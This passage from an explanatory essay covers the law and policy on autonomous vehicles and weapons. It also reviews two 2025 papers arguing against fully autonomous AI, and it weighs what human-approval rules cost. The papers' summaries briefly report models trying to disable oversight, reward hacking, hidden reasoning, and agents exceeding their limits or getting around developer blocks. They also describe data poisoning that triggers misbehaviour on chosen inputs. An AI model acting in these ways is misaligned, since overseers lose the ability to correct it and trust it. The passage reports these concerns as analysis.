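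To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must also be able to travel this way safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, which Waymo used as the benchmark in its own comparison.

The Act divides responsibility according to who is on board:

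- **The authorised self-driving entity**, a company named in a public register, is answerable for the vehicle continuing to pass the test.
- **A licensed operator** must detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody on board is in charge.
- **The user-in-charge**, a person in a position to take over, commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. This immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if the person then walks away from the car.

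The user-in-charge also loses immunity by ignoring a "transition demand", the car's request that the person take control by a certain time. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, but does not set a number of seconds. The car must drive safely during the period and deal safely with the situation if the person never responds.

An offence often depends on what a driver knew or intended, which makes no sense for a car. The Act therefore counts the car's behaviour as an infraction if it would have been an offence with a person in control, assuming that nobody could prove anything about that person's state of mind. The government can fine the company for an infraction, and a single one is also grounds for suspending the authorisation. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of the same type, which matters because a fault in one car's software is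 probably in all the others.

The government must also publish a yearly report on how the vehicles perform and investigate incidents that might justify enforcement. It can require the companies to provide information and attend interviews, and a company that gives false information commits an offence.

These rules close part of Matthias's responsibility gap by requiring a company to answer for the car. They also make it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. A car that meets the 2008 definition can therefore be lawful in Britain, but only if someone is responsible for looking after it.

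Most of this scheme still awaits detailed regulations. In May 2026 the government opened a separate permit scheme that allows trials of passenger services without a driver. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that by early September no operator had completed even its first stage in London. Uber and the British company Wayve instead launched a service under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. A licensed driver sits ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, so these cars are not travelling autonomously under the Act.

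EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the full regulations are planned for 2027. A London Assembly committee wants the regulations to let the city's transport authority issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes.

#### California

California already has driverless taxis in daily service. Its vehicle code defines the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as whoever causes the technology to engage. That definition was little help to a police officer who wanted to ticket a driverless car for an illegal turn. A state law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets officers send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" from July 2026. The notice is not a fine, but it gives the Department of Motor Vehicles a record to act on.

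The same law requires a staffed emergency telephone line and a way for emergency workers at the scene to speak to remote staff. When officials declare an area off limits, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The state's permit rules have long required companies to report collisions within ten days.

The code requires that a car be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and nobody takes over, but this requirement does not cover when the car should stay stopped. Cruise's taxi stopped after hitting the pedestrian in 2023, and the worst of what followed happened because it moved again.

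The department's strongest tool is the permit, because the department can use it to restrict one part of a car's operating domain without restricting the rest. In November 2026, the department stopped Waymo's driverless cars from using freeways but let them continue on city streets.

#### United Nations rules

The United Nations vehicle regulations set technical standards for the countries that apply them. The United States does not apply them. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. At first it allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130.

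The regulation assumes that a driver is available throughout. If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop. Ten seconds would have been enough for most drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but not for the slowest. The car must also record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over, which helps establish afterwards whether the person or the system was driving.

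The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since 2022 treats this requirement as satisfied when a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national law. The treaty therefore leaves each country to decide who is responsible for such a vehicle.

### Weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. The directive therefore follows the loose reading, unlike British vehicle law, which does not count a car as travelling autonomously if a person is ready to brake.

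The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can mean that a person decides whether to launch a weapon into a certain area but doesn't approve the individual target. A crew that sends a Harpy to look for radars might meet the standard if it knows enough about the area and the weapon.

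Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode appears to fit this exemption. The exemption is sensible because such attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot, but it also means lighter review for a kind of weapon that has shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and trained operators.

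Duration matters more in the directive than in the vehicle laws. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further instructions. The directive does not set a number of hours, but a weapon that circled for two days on a two-hour mission would breach it. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, such as a military version of Morris's worm, although both can act for a long time with nobody in control.

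The directive is a department's internal policy and binds no other country. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A group of experts had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

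No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force, but the general law of war still applies, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. In 2023 the Geneva experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes similar limits, and bans on weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Under its proposal the Harpy might remain lawful if it flew only briefly over a suitable area, because it attacks radars, but a similar machine that targeted soldiers would be banned.

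| Law or policy | A system that meets the 2008 definition | Does duration matter? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Lawful with conditions if high-risk; people must be able to stop it | Only in that oversight must last as long as use | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Lawful with authorisation and a responsible company | No | Permits for trials available; full rules planned for 2027 |
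| California's vehicle rules | Lawful with a permit | No | In force |
| UN Regulation 157 | Lawful on suitable roads with a driver available | No | In force where countries apply it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Lawful with conditions; usually needs senior approval | Yes, through the commander's intended period | US policy since 2012; revised in 2023 |
| International law on weapons | Lawful if its use respects the general law of war | Not as a separate rule, though proposals include limits | No specific treaty in force |

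### Proposals to rule out full autonomy

Two groups of researchers argue for going further and ruling out full autonomy. They use the term differently from each other and from Bekey.

#### Mitchell and colleagues

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defines fully autonomous systems as those capable of "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". This is the highest of five levels of autonomy. At the first level, a program only prints a model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

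"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" mainly argues that risk grows as people give up control. The link is clearest in security. At the first four of its five levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions exist, so they can prevent an agent from contacting strangers, for example. An agent that writes its own functions may get around that block in a way nobody foresaw. Steps that are harmless separately can also combine to cause harm.

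Mitchell and colleagues reached this conclusion by collecting statements about agents from product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorting the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judged that more autonomy adds to the risks for safety, security and privacy, and adds both risks and benefits for other values, such as efficiency. Their analysis is useful for identifying what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often things go wrong at each level, so it can't establish that an agent at one level causes more harm than an agent at the level below doing the same job.

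The definition is also ambiguous. The text requires code that goes beyond set constraints, but the table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. A programming assistant that writes a short script and tests it in a sealed environment is therefore fully autonomous according to the table, but according to the text only if it can escape that environment. The text's version is easier to defend, and the agents that acted outside their intended limits in July 2026 show that the risk of systems exceeding their constraints is realistic.

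Few narrow systems fall under either version. A robotaxi, a defibrillator and a Harpy do not write their own programs, however long they run. The scale also does not measure how long a system runs. An agent limited to a fixed set of tools could run for a year and still be at the fourth level, below a top-level agent that might write ten lines of code and finish.

The paper ends with the example of a false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people found the error by checking other warning systems. The example strongly supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. But a ban on only the top level of the scale would not have covered those computers, because they were not writing their own code.

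#### Adewumi and colleagues

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) uses a three-level scale of autonomy. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, and a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its surroundings. A level 3 system can develop its own objectives, and it is fully autonomous if it does so without "responsible human oversight".

On this scale, most narrow AI is at level 1 or 2. X's ranking algorithm adapts to what users do, but engineers choose what it predicts. A narrow system could in principle invent objectives within its one task, but none of the systems discussed earlier clearly does so.

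Their 12 arguments nevertheless apply to narrow systems to very different degrees:

| Argument | The concern | Force against narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | AI may replace its assigned goal with a harmful one | Weak, except for weapons |
| Inherited human faults | AI learns deception and prejudice from human data | Moderate |
| Bias | AI repeats and amplifies social inequalities | Strong, with or without autonomy |
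| Sidestepping control | Some models have tried to disable oversight | Weak so far; the evidence is from language models |
| Selfish coordination | Agents pursue their own goals at others' expense | Moderate; trading programs can do something similar |
| Reward hacking | Training rewards a high score, not the intended result | Strong where the score is a poor substitute |
| Hidden reasoning | A model's stated reasons may omit the real ones | Weak; most narrow systems state none |
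| Ethical dilemmas | People disagree about what a machine should do | Moderate |
| Security | Attackers can corrupt training data | Strong |
| Job losses | AI replaces workers | Strong, with or without autonomy |
| Blind trust | People stop checking AI's answers | Strong |
| More incidents | Reports of harm have risen sharply | Unclear |

Oversight alone may not be enough to keep a system secure. In studies that Adewumi and colleagues cite, sometimes fewer than 50 corrupted training examples made a neural network misbehave on chosen inputs without changing its overall performance. A supervisor watching its average results would not notice the problem.

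The argument from incidents is weaker. Reports of AI incidents in the news stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 after February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT became available. But early ChatGPT did nothing after each answer until a person replied, so greater use and more press attention could explain much of the rise without any increase in autonomy.

Adewumi and colleagues make an exception to the level 3 threshold for weapons. They hold that even level 2 lethal autonomous weapons are enough to threaten humanity's existence if they lack responsible oversight. This is plausible for a system connected to nuclear missiles, but hard to accept for a single drone that adapts its route.

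They also answer six objections. One is that developers could simply build AI that is friendly to people. They reply that many already try, and that the training methods have side effects such as flattery. They consider safety protocols worthwhile but not a guarantee of safety, and they note that agents that cooperate with people today might later change their goals. Some philosophers hold that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical. They answer that people are autonomous and often behave badly. Other critics think full autonomy is impossible because an AI would have no reason to change its final goal, but recent experiments suggest that models can depart from the goals they are given.

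These replies are reasonable, but they mostly concern language models and more general AI. The remaining objection is that human involvement slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and leave them with less sense of their own value and less control over their lives. That would be a serious harm, but the reply does not address the concern about how many people a slower or less reliable system would kill.

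The proposal also depends heavily on the meaning of "responsible human oversight", which Adewumi and colleagues deliberately leave developers and other interested parties to decide for each use. Waymo could reasonably argue that its remote staff provide such oversight, and a critic could argue that they do not because nobody watches each car. Without a minimum standard, the rule might change very little.

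### When requiring a person costs lives

A rule that a person must approve each action prevents some mistakes but delays every correct action. Suppose a share e of a machine's proposed actions are mistaken, a person catches a share c of those mistakes, and each mistake caught avoids harm H. If waiting for approval does harm D whenever the machine was right, the rule is worthwhile only if:

e × c × H > (1 − e) × D

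An implanted defibrillator fails this test badly. Suppose one shock in ten is mistaken, a doctor would catch 90 per cent of those, and an unnecessary shock counts as 1 unit of harm and a death as 100. The American Heart Association usually estimates that each minute without a shock lowers a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by 7 to 10 per cent, so a three-minute wait for approval would cause about 25 units of harm for each patient who needed the shock. The left side, the harm prevented, is then 0.09, and the right side, the harm caused by waiting, is 22.5. The rule would do about 250 times as much harm as it prevented.

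Nuclear launch is the opposite case. If 99 warnings in 100 are false and officers recognise 99 per cent of the false ones, human approval is worthwhile unless delaying a justified launch is at least about 98 times as bad as launching by mistake. The formula overstates the value of human approval in both cases, because it ignores the correct actions that people would wrongly block.

Nobody can approve each steering movement of a driverless car, so lawmakers have to decide whether to require a driver on board. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 310 fewer injury crashes per 100 million miles than average human drivers would. A law that kept people driving instead would give up that benefit, if the figures hold for the roads in question. A law requiring a safety driver in each driverless car might keep most of the benefit, but the extra wages would probably mean fewer such cars, and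 the driver might not stay alert.

This argument counts mainly against rules that require a person's approval or presence whatever the task. It does not justify removing every human safeguard. California's freeway restriction on Waymo, for example, did not reduce the benefit on city streets. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal is also mostly compatible with the argument, because they accept semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

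The need for speed also supports operating without human control in war, since a Patriot crew waiting for permission may be too late to stop a ballistic missile. Adewumi and colleagues cite a philosopher, Riesen, who defends fully autonomous weapons on moral grounds if they can reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen does not explain whose laws these are or how anyone would validate the reliability. The first objection is fairly weak, because nearly every country has accepted the Geneva Conventions. The second is much stronger, because an army can't test how a weapon will treat civilians in a war that has not started the way Waymo could collect evidence from ordinary driving.
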